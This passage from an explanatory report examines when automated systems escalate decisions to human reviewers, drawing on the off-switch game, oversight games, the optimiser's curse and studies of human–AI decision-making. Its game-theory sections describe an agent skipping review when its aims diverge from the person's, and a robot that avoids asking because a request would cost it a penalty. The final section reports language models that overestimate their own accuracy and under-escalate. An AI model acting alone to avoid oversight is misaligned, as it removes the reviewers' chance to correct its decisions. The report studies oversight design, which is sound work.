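Changing the gap trigger's margin wouldn't fix this, because the right margin depends on the error. With an error of 200, a perfect review is worth its cost whenever the gap is below about 314, but with an error of 50, the gap has to be below about 45. With an error under 12.5, even an exact tie isn't worth reviewing. The controller's fixed margin of 10 is too wide in case 1 and far too narrow in case 4.

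The damage trigger has a similar weakness. If the model's error is always about 10% of the damage, a tie is worth reviewing once the damage exceeds about 125, so a damage threshold works fairly well for ties. It works badly when one option is far ahead of the others, as in case 3.

### A reviewer who knows a little more than the model

The value of a perfect reviewer is useful mainly as an upper limit on the value of a real one. The duty engineer knows things the model doesn't, such as the state of a culvert or what a farmer said last week. Suppose that, given the model's prediction, this knowledge has a correlation of 0.3 with the true lead. It then accounts for 0.3², or 9%, of the variance in the model's error. Combining it with the prediction moves the estimated lead up or down by a typical amount of $0.3s$, whereas perfect knowledge would move it by $s$. The same formula applies, with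 $0.3s$ in place of $s$.

The value of review falls from 80 to about 24 in case 2, still well above the cost of 5. In case 4 it falls from 40 to about 1.2, so review is no longer worth its cost. The lead in case 4 is 100 and the engineer's knowledge typically shifts the estimate by 60, so it overturns the decision only about one time in twenty. Case 2 is an exact tie, so any shift matters. A reviewer with a correlation of 0.07 would be worth consulting in case 2, but case 4 needs a correlation of about 0.43.

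The weaker the reviewer, the more the value test resembles a gap trigger that skips low-stakes decisions. With an error of 200 and a correlation of 0.3, the break-even gap falls from 314 to about 60.

The calculation also assumes that the engineer weighs their own knowledge correctly against the model's. An engineer who does so can't make the decision worse on average, but one who effectively picks at random loses half the gap between the options, which is 50 in case 4 and 500 in case 3. A careless reviewer therefore does the most harm where one option is clearly ahead, and the damage trigger escalates some decisions like this. How well people judge such cases is an empirical question.

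### Asking now or later

Both rules compare asking now with deciding now, but a system can sometimes wait for more evidence. In Shaikh's method, the small model updates its estimate of its chance of success after every token (a word or piece of a word) and can ask for help at any point. The simple rule compares handing over immediately with finishing alone. It counts the remaining work against finishing alone, so it asks most readily at the start, when there is the least evidence.

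In a simulation with 40 tokens per task, an initial success rate of 60% and a helper who was right 90% of the time, that rule handed 68% of tasks to the helper and got 93.4% right. A rule that also counted the value of further evidence handed over 40% and got 96.0% right, at lower cost. Its threshold stayed below 10% until the last token, then jumped to 75%, the value of $q - c/L$ in the simulation. Shaikh warns against drawing conclusions from 96.0% being higher than the helper's own 90%, because the simulated helper does equally well on easy and hard tasks.

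In a first test with real models, coding problems were passed from a small model to one about five times its size. The results confirmed two of Shaikh's three preregistered predictions, including that asking midway beats checking finished answers at equal cost. The test used a constant threshold, so it did not test the rule that did best in the simulation.

The reservoir system should use free information before it calls a person. If the next rainfall forecast arrives in an hour and the gates can wait that long, the forecast may widen a gap from 100 to 400 and make the call unnecessary.

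### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, derives the same formula in a model of whether a machine would let a person turn it off. A robot can act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. The action is worth $U$ to the person, and switching off is worth 0. The robot tries to maximize the person's utility but is unsure what $U$ is. If it waits, a rational person allows the action when $U$ is positive and presses the switch when $U$ is negative, so waiting yields the larger of $U$ and 0. A perfect reviewer yields the same value when the second option is to do nothing.

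The robot's incentive to wait is its gain over the better of acting and switching off:

$$\Delta = \min\{\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the incentive reduces to $\sigma[\varphi(z) - z\Phi(-z)]$ with $z = |\mu|/\sigma$. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 200, the incentive is about 40, as in case 4. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and disappears when the robot is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

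They also model a person who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. This person allows the action with probability $1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more errors. For example, an action might be worth 300 with probability two thirds and −300 with probability one third. A robot that acts without asking gets 100 on average, and waiting for a person who makes no mistakes adds another 100. At $\beta = 300$ the person is wrong 27% of the time, and waiting gains 19 compared with acting. At $\beta = 600$ the person is wrong 38% of the time, and waiting loses 13. Waiting breaks even when the person is wrong one third of the time, which is how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking. This is the same comparison as Shaikh's between $p$ and $q$. When the robot's expected value for the action is exactly zero, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, however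 unreliable the person is, as long as asking itself causes no loss.

In the game, asking *is* free. A system that has to pay for reviews should wait only when $\Delta$ exceeds the cost.

The person in the game also knows $U$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as an advantage people have by definition, but points out that they may have inconsistent preferences or be too slow to process the data, as in millisecond stock trading. The machine may reason better and faster but know less about what the person wants. At the reservoir, the engineer probably knows more than the model about what people in the valley would mind most, but less about tomorrow's rain. If most of the model's error of 200 comes from the rainfall forecast, a review can correct very little of it, and the correlation that matters is low.

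### When the two sides want different things

The robot in the off-switch game has no aims of its own. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a series of decisions by an agent whose aims match the person's less closely. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act alone or ask, and the person chooses at the same time whether to trust or oversee. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask.

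The main theorem assumes that a single function tracks what the agent and the person each gain by changing their own behaviour, and that the person gets no separate benefit from being asked. Under these conditions, whenever the agent does better by acting alone than by asking, the person does no worse. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for each question and for each act of oversight.

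Overman and Bayati tested this in a small grid world with lava that the agent had not encountered in training. The penalty was 50 for touching lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, so a review was worthwhile once the chance of touching lava exceeded roughly 0.4%. The simulated person knew only which moves were safe and chose among them at random. The rate of unsafe moves fell from about 15% to zero, and the agent and simulated person went from intervening in about half the steps to 28%. A second experiment used 144 office-type tasks with software tools, but a language model played both the person and the agent, so it is not evidence about human reviewers.

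The guarantee is weaker if the agent's aims differ from the person's. If the value of any way of behaving differs between them by at most $\delta$, the agent's preference for acting alone implies the same preference in the person only if it is stronger than $2\delta$. At the reservoir, a perfect review never makes the decision worse, so the most the controller can gain by skipping one is its cost of 5. The guarantee therefore requires $\delta$ to be below 2.5, or 2,500 euros, which is very little when floods cost millions. An operator who pays for every review but only part of the flood damage will differ from the residents by far more than that. The operator's finding that a review isn't worth its cost is then weak evidence that the residents would agree.

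A second result instead limits the harm to the person when the agent switches from asking to acting. If each side's reward differs from a shared reward by at most $\kappa$ per step, the switch can reduce the person's discounted reward by at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards. With $\kappa = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is 400. This is a worst case. When Overman and Bayati gave the two sides different penalties in the lava world, the two sides intervened at different rates but still reached zero unsafe moves.

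Even when the person and the system have identical aims, a review can fail because the person infers nothing from being asked. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grab from a top shelf. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is broken. The robot's sensors show a broken bracket, which the floor operator can't see. She puts the chance of a fault at 30%, so to her the grab is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, and she would allow it if asked. The robot predicts this, so it avoids the penalty of 100 for asking, makes the grab and brings down the shelf.

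If the operator understands that the robot asks only when it has detected a fault, she will know from the call to stop the grab. Asking is then worthwhile as long as the robot estimates more than a 12% chance (100/840) that she is someone who would want it stopped. Tong suggests designing the interface so that calls are credible, or rare enough to be informative. A trigger that fires on every release above a fixed damage threshold makes calls less informative, because the engineer learns only that the release is large.

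### When fixed triggers are better

The value test measures improvement on the model's own score, so it assigns no value to a review that would bring in something the score leaves out. Disputed weights are a partial exception. In the earlier choice between releasing and holding the water, the weight on displacing a household for a week could reasonably be anything from 20 to 40, and releasing led by 200 minus six times that weight. If every weight in the range is equally likely to be right, releasing leads by 20 on average, but a reviewer who knew the right weight would raise the score by 6.7 on average, slightly more than the review costs. So the test can handle a dispute about values if a right answer exists and the reviewer knows it. If the options are on a par, there is no right weight to find, and the 6.7 measures nothing. Someone who accepts Chang's argument needs a separate trigger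 for such cases.

The test also treats each decision in isolation. A review can be useful later even if it doesn't change the decision at hand, because it gives the operators an independent judgement to compare with the model's. A system that never escalates confident decisions gives its operators little evidence of when it is confidently wrong. A fixed trigger, or a random sample of decisions sent to people, would provide some of that evidence. What is lost by doing a review also varies. When several cases arrive in one night, reviewing one means losing whatever a review of another would have gained. People who think that residents are owed a human decision will want a review even where it gains nothing.

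The rule for when to ask depends on accurate estimates of the model's probability of success. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where asking and acting have the same expected loss, the extra loss from using a wrong estimate is at most $L$ times the average distance between the estimated and true probabilities. Confident mistakes are dangerous because the system does not ask for help with them. When Shaikh's simulation gave 30% of the tasks that the small model would fail the same signals as tasks it would get right, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%.

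One approach is to learn from data when to defer. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces this work back to Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970. Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri argued that a threshold on a model's confidence is generally not the best rule unless the model is already as accurate as the data allow, and they proposed training a second function to decide when to abstain. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag instead added "defer" to the answers a model can choose. Shaikh prefers to estimate the probability of success separately and apply the costs afterwards, so that people can inspect the estimate and a change in the cost of a review doesn't require retraining. That seems the better choice for a reservoir, where large storms are too rare to train a deferral rule on.

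The value of reviewing case 3 depends heavily on the error estimate. The error would have to be about 510 instead of 200 for a perfect review to be worth its cost of 5. A rare but large mistake changes the result much more easily. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an unmapped campsite adds 5,000 to the damage from releasing the water. If the campsite is there, holding is better by 4,000, so a review by someone who knows about it is worth 1% of that, or 40. Under the bell curve, such an event is practically impossible, because it lies 25 standard deviations from the prediction. Yet a chance of one in 800 would be enough to cover the cost of the review. The operators can hardly rule out a chance that small, so they have good reason to keep a damage trigger alongside the value test, provided that the engineer is likely to know about such hazards.

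## Whether people decide these cases better than the model

The campsite example assumes that the engineer knows something the model does not and will use that knowledge well. If this is doubtful, there is a strong case for leaving the decision to the model. If the model predicts better than the reviewer, most overrides make the outcome worse, and the operator still pays for the review.

### The case for leaving the decision to the model

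Suppose the model picks the better of two options 90% of the time, the engineer picks it 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 26% of storms, with the model right in 18% of all storms and the engineer right in 8%. An engineer who overrides the model whenever they disagree makes more than two decisions worse for each one they improve.

Escalation makes the reviewer's job harder because it selects atypical cases. In case 4 of the four storms, the controller's choice has a 69% chance of being the better one. An engineer who is right in 90% of ordinary storms might be right in only 60% of storms like that, which is worse than the controller. This argument against review is weakest for exact ties, where the model is right half the time and any reviewer who does better than chance would help. It is strongest for the damage trigger, which also escalates decisions that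 the model almost certainly has right, such as case 3.

The best-known early evidence comes from bail hearings, where American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on New York City cases and simulated using its predictions to decide who went home. They estimated that this could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the estimates rely on cases reaching strict and lenient judges more or less at random.

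Those judges had no score from the model. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who did see an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to use more relevant information that it lacked and to overreact less to striking events. An operator can find out which kind of engineer it employs only by recording overrides and how they turned out.

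Medicine has since produced similar comparisons. In *ScreenTrustCAD*, a Swedish trial, radiologists and an AI system read the same mammograms. The AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), according to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. It dates from 2023 and current models are much stronger, so a repeat of the trial would probably favour the model by at least as much.

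Both results have limits that matter for the reservoir. A written case contains everything the examiner thought relevant, so a doctor can't use extra information, such as how the patient looks, which might be a person's main advantage. Laboratory comparisons can also make the model look better than it would in practice. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of studies in which radiologists read collections of scans for research. The AI systems had an average AUC of 0.87 and the radiologists 0.81. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a random scan with cancer as more suspicious than a random scan without it. When the comparison used the original readings from real screening programmes, the two performed about equally.

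### When the reviewer can see the model's answer

The reservoir engineer receives the model's predictions with each case, and these can influence the engineer even when they are wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and neglect evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80% correctly when it was right and 20% when it was wrong.

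Training may not solve this. Sánchez reports a later trial in which wrong advice from a language model still misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy. He rates the evidence of harm as only a signal, because it comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and says it doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

He applies the same caution to a study of lost skill in colonoscopy. In examinations done without AI, doctors found adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of patients before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Something else may have changed between the two periods. But it is plausible that doctors lost skill through lack of practice, and a reservoir engineer who sees only the escalated storms would get even less practice.

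People also make the opposite mistake and discount good advice. In an experiment, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether 180 radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The history improved diagnoses, but the AI predictions did not do so consistently, because the radiologists gave them too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless someone can correct these errors, it is usually best to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

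Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. The pairs tended to do better than the person alone when the person was the stronger partner, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

The best counterexample is *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, which studied hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The workers decide whether to investigate reports of child maltreatment and see a risk score for each one. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had probably noticed that the score didn't fit the caller's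 account and the family's records, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had only the image, which the supposed AI had also seen.

The kind of help a model gives also matters. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients that Sánchez reviews, software that marked suspicious spots on the live video raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it. An engineer can check in much the same way whether there are no tents in the lower field, but can't check a prediction that releasing the water will cause damage of 2,000 that way.

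### A risk score that decides how many people look

The best evidence for selective review comes from breast screening in southwest Sweden. European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The *MASAI* trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, either to that procedure or to one in which an AI risk score determined the number of readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how it worked:

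1. The AI gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each score covered about a tenth of all scans.
2. One radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10, and the second could see the first one's assessment.
3. The radiologists saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI could also mark suspicious areas, but the radiologists looked at the scan without the marks first.
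4. The trial's instructions were to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.
5. Radiologists could take a difficult scan to a meeting, where two of them decided together.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the cancers found and the workload in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later published the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are those that screening failed to detect and that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one.

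| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two readers for every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The number of false alarms hardly changed, at 772 in one group and 765 in the other. The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. But the interval does rule out an increase of more than 20%, which the trial was designed to do.

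The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82, against 93 in the other group). Randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would otherwise have come to light after the follow-up ended, or might never have harmed the woman. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which counts against overdiagnosis as the whole explanation. But Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

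Results from routine practice are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that cancer detection in a German study of 463,094 women was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, the rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 after AI was introduced, and false positives fell. Unlike MASAI, neither comparison was randomised.

MASAI only partly supports a damage trigger, because its score ranks scans by cancer risk and doesn't estimate harm. This may not matter much in screening, where the harm of missing a cancer varies far less between women than their chance of having one, but at the reservoir the harm varies enormously from storm to storm.

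The trial also had at least one person read every scan. Its trigger determined whether a second person read the scan, whereas the reservoir controller's trigger determines whether anyone reviews the decision. An equivalent trial would have let the AI clear low-scoring scans alone. The procedure combined several changes, so it is unclear how much of the extra detection came from sending the right scans to a second reader and how much came from the marks, the visible score or the instruction about the riskiest 1%.

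MASAI supports the value-of-review test at least as well as it supports a damage trigger, because its trigger sends second readers to roughly the cases where they are most likely to change the decision. Earlier studies of the same software found that 87–90% of the cancers that screening detects had a score of 10. At MASAI's detection rate, about one woman in eighteen in the top-scoring tenth would have a detected cancer, compared with fewer than one in a thousand in the rest. Even the highest-scoring scans are therefore mostly normal, which makes the decision to recall hard, while "no recall" is nearly always right for low scores.

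The same earlier studies found that only 45% of interval cancers got a score of 10, so more than half of the cancers that people had missed would not have triggered a second reading. A better model doesn't necessarily flag more of them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers instead of 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers instead of 45.0%, so the improvement was in cancers that radiologists were already finding.

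### Calling a second person when the first disagrees with the model

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a different trigger for review. A person and a model decide independently. Their decision stands if they agree, and a second person decides if they don't. The procedure works like a majority vote of three people, with the model replacing one of them.

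Let $p_H$ be the probability that a person is right and $p_M$ the probability that the model is. If all three judgements are independent, the tree is right with probability

$$p_H^2 + 2\,p_H(1-p_H)\,p_M$$

The first term covers cases in which both people would be right, whether or not the model is. The second covers cases in which only one of them would be right and the model is right too. If people are right 80% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time, the tree is right in 0.64 + 0.288, or 92.8%, of cases. A vote among three people would be right in 89.6%. The tree needs an average of 1.26 people per decision, compared with 2.32 for the vote.

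The tree's answer differs from the model's only when both people oppose the model. If two people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they are right 94% of the time when they agree, so the tree beats any model less accurate than that. But people tend to make the same mistakes, which makes a second opinion much less useful.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on existing data in which people and a model had judged the same cases and the right answer was known. The six datasets cover two kinds of skin-cancer image, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and two sets of geopolitical forecasts. For each case, they took pairs of people, placed the model's judgement between theirs and recorded what the tree would have decided.

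The tree beat the three-person vote on all six datasets, by 2.3 percentage points (rearrest) to 10.4 (one of the skin-cancer sets), while using 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. It also beat groups of 15 people. But the model alone beat the tree on all six. On five of them, people's judgements resembled each other's more than they resembled the model's, so the second person often repeated the first person's error.

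This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the tree for its accuracy. Berger and colleagues defend it partly on other grounds, including trust, the fallibility of AI and laws that require a person to be involved. The study also had no real second reviewers, and a reviewer who knows that a colleague and the model have disagreed may judge the case differently.

The designer can also adjust the model's threshold for voting to open the gates. If the model always votes against opening them, both people must approve a release, which might suit an act that nobody can undo. If it always votes for opening them, one person's approval is enough. Settings between these extremes trade off wrongly opening the gates against wrongly keeping them closed.

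Disagreement and a small utility gap pick out different cases. The gap is calculated from the model's own scores, so it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes with confidence. If the controller scores releasing 1,000 higher than holding because its maps don't show the campsite, the gap is too large to trigger a review. An engineer who knows about the campsite will choose to hold, and the disagreement will bring in a second person.

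The drawback is that somebody has to judge every storm, even when the answer is obvious. The tree's rules also don't depend on the stakes. In case 1, where the options are equal at 40, the engineer and an arbitrary tie-break will disagree about half the time, and the operator will wake a second engineer for a choice worth less than 1,000 euros on average. An operator could limit the tree to storms above a certain size, or run it on a random sample of the others to look for confident errors.

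The cases in all six datasets also have right answers. If holding and releasing are on a par in Chang's sense, two sensible people may well choose differently, and a third opinion will produce a majority without showing that either was mistaken.

### Dividing the work in a triage simulation

Accuracy is only one of the reasons people give for wanting a person involved. Another is that someone should be in control. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried to measure this in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*. In February 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, they asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor who has to send 16 patients to intensive care, a ward or home treatment. There were three intensive-care beds and six ward beds, and too many of the patients were severely ill. The participants first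 worked alone, and then with a software agent in three ways, in random order:

- The agent gave information and advice, and the participant decided.
- The participant assigned some patients to the agent and decided on the rest.
- The agent decided on every patient, following medical guidelines and moral preferences that the participant had stated beforehand.

Participants' ratings of their own control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, and neither did their satisfaction with the decisions in hindsight. According to the paper's abstract, participants were able to exercise more control when they received advice or shared out the patients. This claim rests on other measures, mainly how often one medical expert judged that the decisions complied with the guidelines. Van den Bosch and colleagues concede that compliance is weak evidence of control, since a team can follow the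 rules by coincidence.

On that measure, sharing out the patients did best and advice came second. The autonomous agent did not do significantly better than people working alone. More patients also survived in the simulation under the first two arrangements. One likely reason is that participants sometimes sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward, against the guidelines, to keep an intensive-care bed for someone in worse condition who might arrive later. The agent could not follow such a change of plan.

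Participants reported the least moral burden when the agent decided everything, but they also liked the task less. Lower moral burden went with worse decisions, and neither clearly affected how much control participants felt they had. Operators may therefore learn little about whether the reviews work by asking their engineers whether they feel in control.

The preferences participants stated beforehand about how much age or occupation should count did not predict their decisions, even when they worked alone. The autonomous agent was therefore following values its instructor did not act on. This is one small study of lay people in a game, and everyone did the unassisted round first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement. But it is a reason to be cautious about asking a water authority to state its priorities in a questionnaire and then never consulting it again.

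Dividing up the patients is the arrangement closest to escalation, except that the participant chose which cases to keep. In the reservoir design the model selects which cases to pass on, and it can't pass on a case because of a difficulty it hasn't detected.

### What a useful review needs

The reviewers who did well mostly had information that the model lacked. The best bail judges did, and the hotline workers probably did too. Clinical history helped Agarwal's radiologists, although the AI predictions did not. An operator could therefore ask the engineer for the missing information and have the model weigh it.

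*When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar on about 3,400 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. A language model rated each paper on ten aspects. The method then selected a few aspects for people to rate, favoring those that strongly affect the paper's final review score and that the model's ratings leave uncertain. It combined the human and model ratings to predict that score. With 20–30% of the human ratings, the predictions were about as good as with all of them.

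Tan and colleagues treat the human ratings as correct, so their results can't show that people judge papers better than the model. The results do show that a few well-chosen questions can replace most of a full review. At the reservoir, the engineer might answer "Is anyone camping by the river tonight?", and the controller would then score both options again. The engineer would have no recommendation to accept or resist, so automation bias should matter less. But somebody has to think of the question, and an engineer who looks at the whole case may notice something no question covers.

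For that kind of review, the engineer should form a view before seeing the model's ranking. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD did not know the AI's results. One radiologist plus the AI did at least as well as two radiologists, finding 1.04 times as many cancers with half the human readings. In MASAI, the radiologists saw the AI's marks only after their first look, although they did see its risk score. A controller could send the engineer the forecast, the map and the two options, and reveal its own choice only after the engineer has recorded theirs. The operator can then also learn something about the model from the engineer's answer, because the engineer can't have copied the model's choice.

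A review of this kind takes longer than approving a recommendation. The evidence is thinnest on how time pressure affects reviewers, because none of these studies compared hurried reviewers with unhurried ones. A reservoir also keeps filling during the review, whereas a mammogram doesn't change while a radiologist reads it. An engineer called six hours before the storm has time to phone the campsite, but one called ten minutes before the gates have to open will probably approve whatever the model recommends. The operator will then have paid 5,000 euros for a review that left the decision to the model.

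## Whether the model's own estimates can be trusted to call for review

Even a careful engineer can't correct a decision that the controller never sends for review. Both triggers for review, high damage and a close decision, depend on the model's own estimates. The triggers can fail when the model leaves out a harm, gives a harm the wrong probability, or chooses an option whose damage it has underestimated.

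The unmapped campsite is a harm that the model leaves out. Suppose something like it adds 5,000 to the damage in one storm in a hundred, and the model's predictions are otherwise right. The model then underestimates damage by an average of 50 per storm, so its average prediction looks almost perfect when compared with the average outcome. Adding 50 to every prediction would correct the average, but a release with predicted damage of 900 and actual damage of 5,900 would then have a prediction of 950, still under the threshold of 1,000. A worst-case average doesn't help either, because the campsite is not among the model's possible outcomes.

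A wrong probability can have the same effect. If the model gives a 10% chance to a levee breach that would cause damage of 5,000, the estimated expected damage is 500 and the controller acts alone. If the true chance is 30%, the expected damage is 1,500 and a person should have decided.

### The optimiser's curse

The third failure occurs even if the model's predictions are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, the result is on average disappointing. The highest estimate is likely to be one with a lucky error. For a controller that looks for the lowest damage, the argument is as follows:

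1. Let $j$ be the option that would really cause the least damage, and $i$ the option with the lowest prediction, which the controller chooses.
2. The actual damage $D_i$ is at least $D_j$, because no option causes less damage than $j$.
3. The prediction $P_i$ is at most $P_j$, because no option has a lower prediction than $i$.
4. Therefore $D_i - P_i \ge D_j - P_j$, which means that the model underestimates the damage from $i$ by at least as much as it underestimates the damage from $j$.
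5. The choice of $j$ doesn't depend on the predictions, so if the model is unbiased, $D_j - P_j$ averages zero. On average, then, the model underestimates the option it chooses, or at best gets it right.

Suppose the controller can choose among five release schedules. Each would cause damage of 1,150, and the model predicts each with an independent error whose standard deviation is 200. The lowest of five draws from a standard bell curve averages −1.163, so the lowest prediction averages 1,150 − 1.163 × 200, or about 917. Any one prediction has a 22.7% chance of falling below the threshold of 1,000. The chance that all five are above it is $0.773^5$, or about 28%, so the damage trigger fails to fire in the other 72% of storms, although a person should have decided every time. More options make this worse:

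| Number of options | Average of the lowest prediction | How often the damage trigger fails to fire |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 23% |
| 2 | 1,037 | 40% |
| 5 | 917 | 72% |
| 10 | 842 | 92% |
| 30 | 741 | over 99.9% |

The gap trigger doesn't make up for this. The five schedules are exactly tied, but the two lowest predictions differ by 134 on average, and the difference is below the margin of 10 in only about 6% of storms.

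The curse is strongest when the options are close in value and weakens when some are clearly better than others. Smith and Winkler simulated choices among three options and varied the distance between their true values. Their 2007 correction fixed errors in the original paper's numbers and shows a larger effect that decreases more slowly. When the true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. The shortfall is 0.21 at two standard deviations apart and 0.07 at three. If the standard deviation of the error is 200, those shortfalls are 108, 42 and 14.

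The example also overstates the problem for a real reservoir, because it treats the errors in the five schedules' predictions as independent. In practice, one rainfall forecast affects every schedule, and an error that raises or lowers all the predictions together doesn't favour any of them. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all five schedules, the lowest prediction averages 1,034 and the trigger fails in about 43% of storms, which is still nearly twice the rate for a single option.

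### Language models that decide when to escalate

In many newer systems, a language model both makes the decision and judges whether to hand it over to a human, with no separate code to compare numbers. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight language models make that judgement. They used records of human decisions and behaviour in five domains: hotel bookings that guests kept or cancelled, loan applications, Wikipedia comments that people labelled toxic or not, film ratings, and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

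Each model first predicted the recorded answer and then chose between acting on its prediction and escalating. In most tests the prompt included a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. By varying the hint, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases, which they call its implicit threshold.

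| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

The thresholds come from straight lines fitted to the results. A threshold over 100% means that, according to the line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. The prompts in this test gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But an operator who replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would lower the threshold by 38 points without changing any rules. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

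DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hint and recorded how often each model escalated. They worked out which stated accuracy would have produced the same rate, and treated it as the model's estimate of its own accuracy. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case, such as applicants with high credit scores. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78% only because its errors cancelled out. Its estimates were up to 38 points too low for some loans and up to 27 points too high for some comments.

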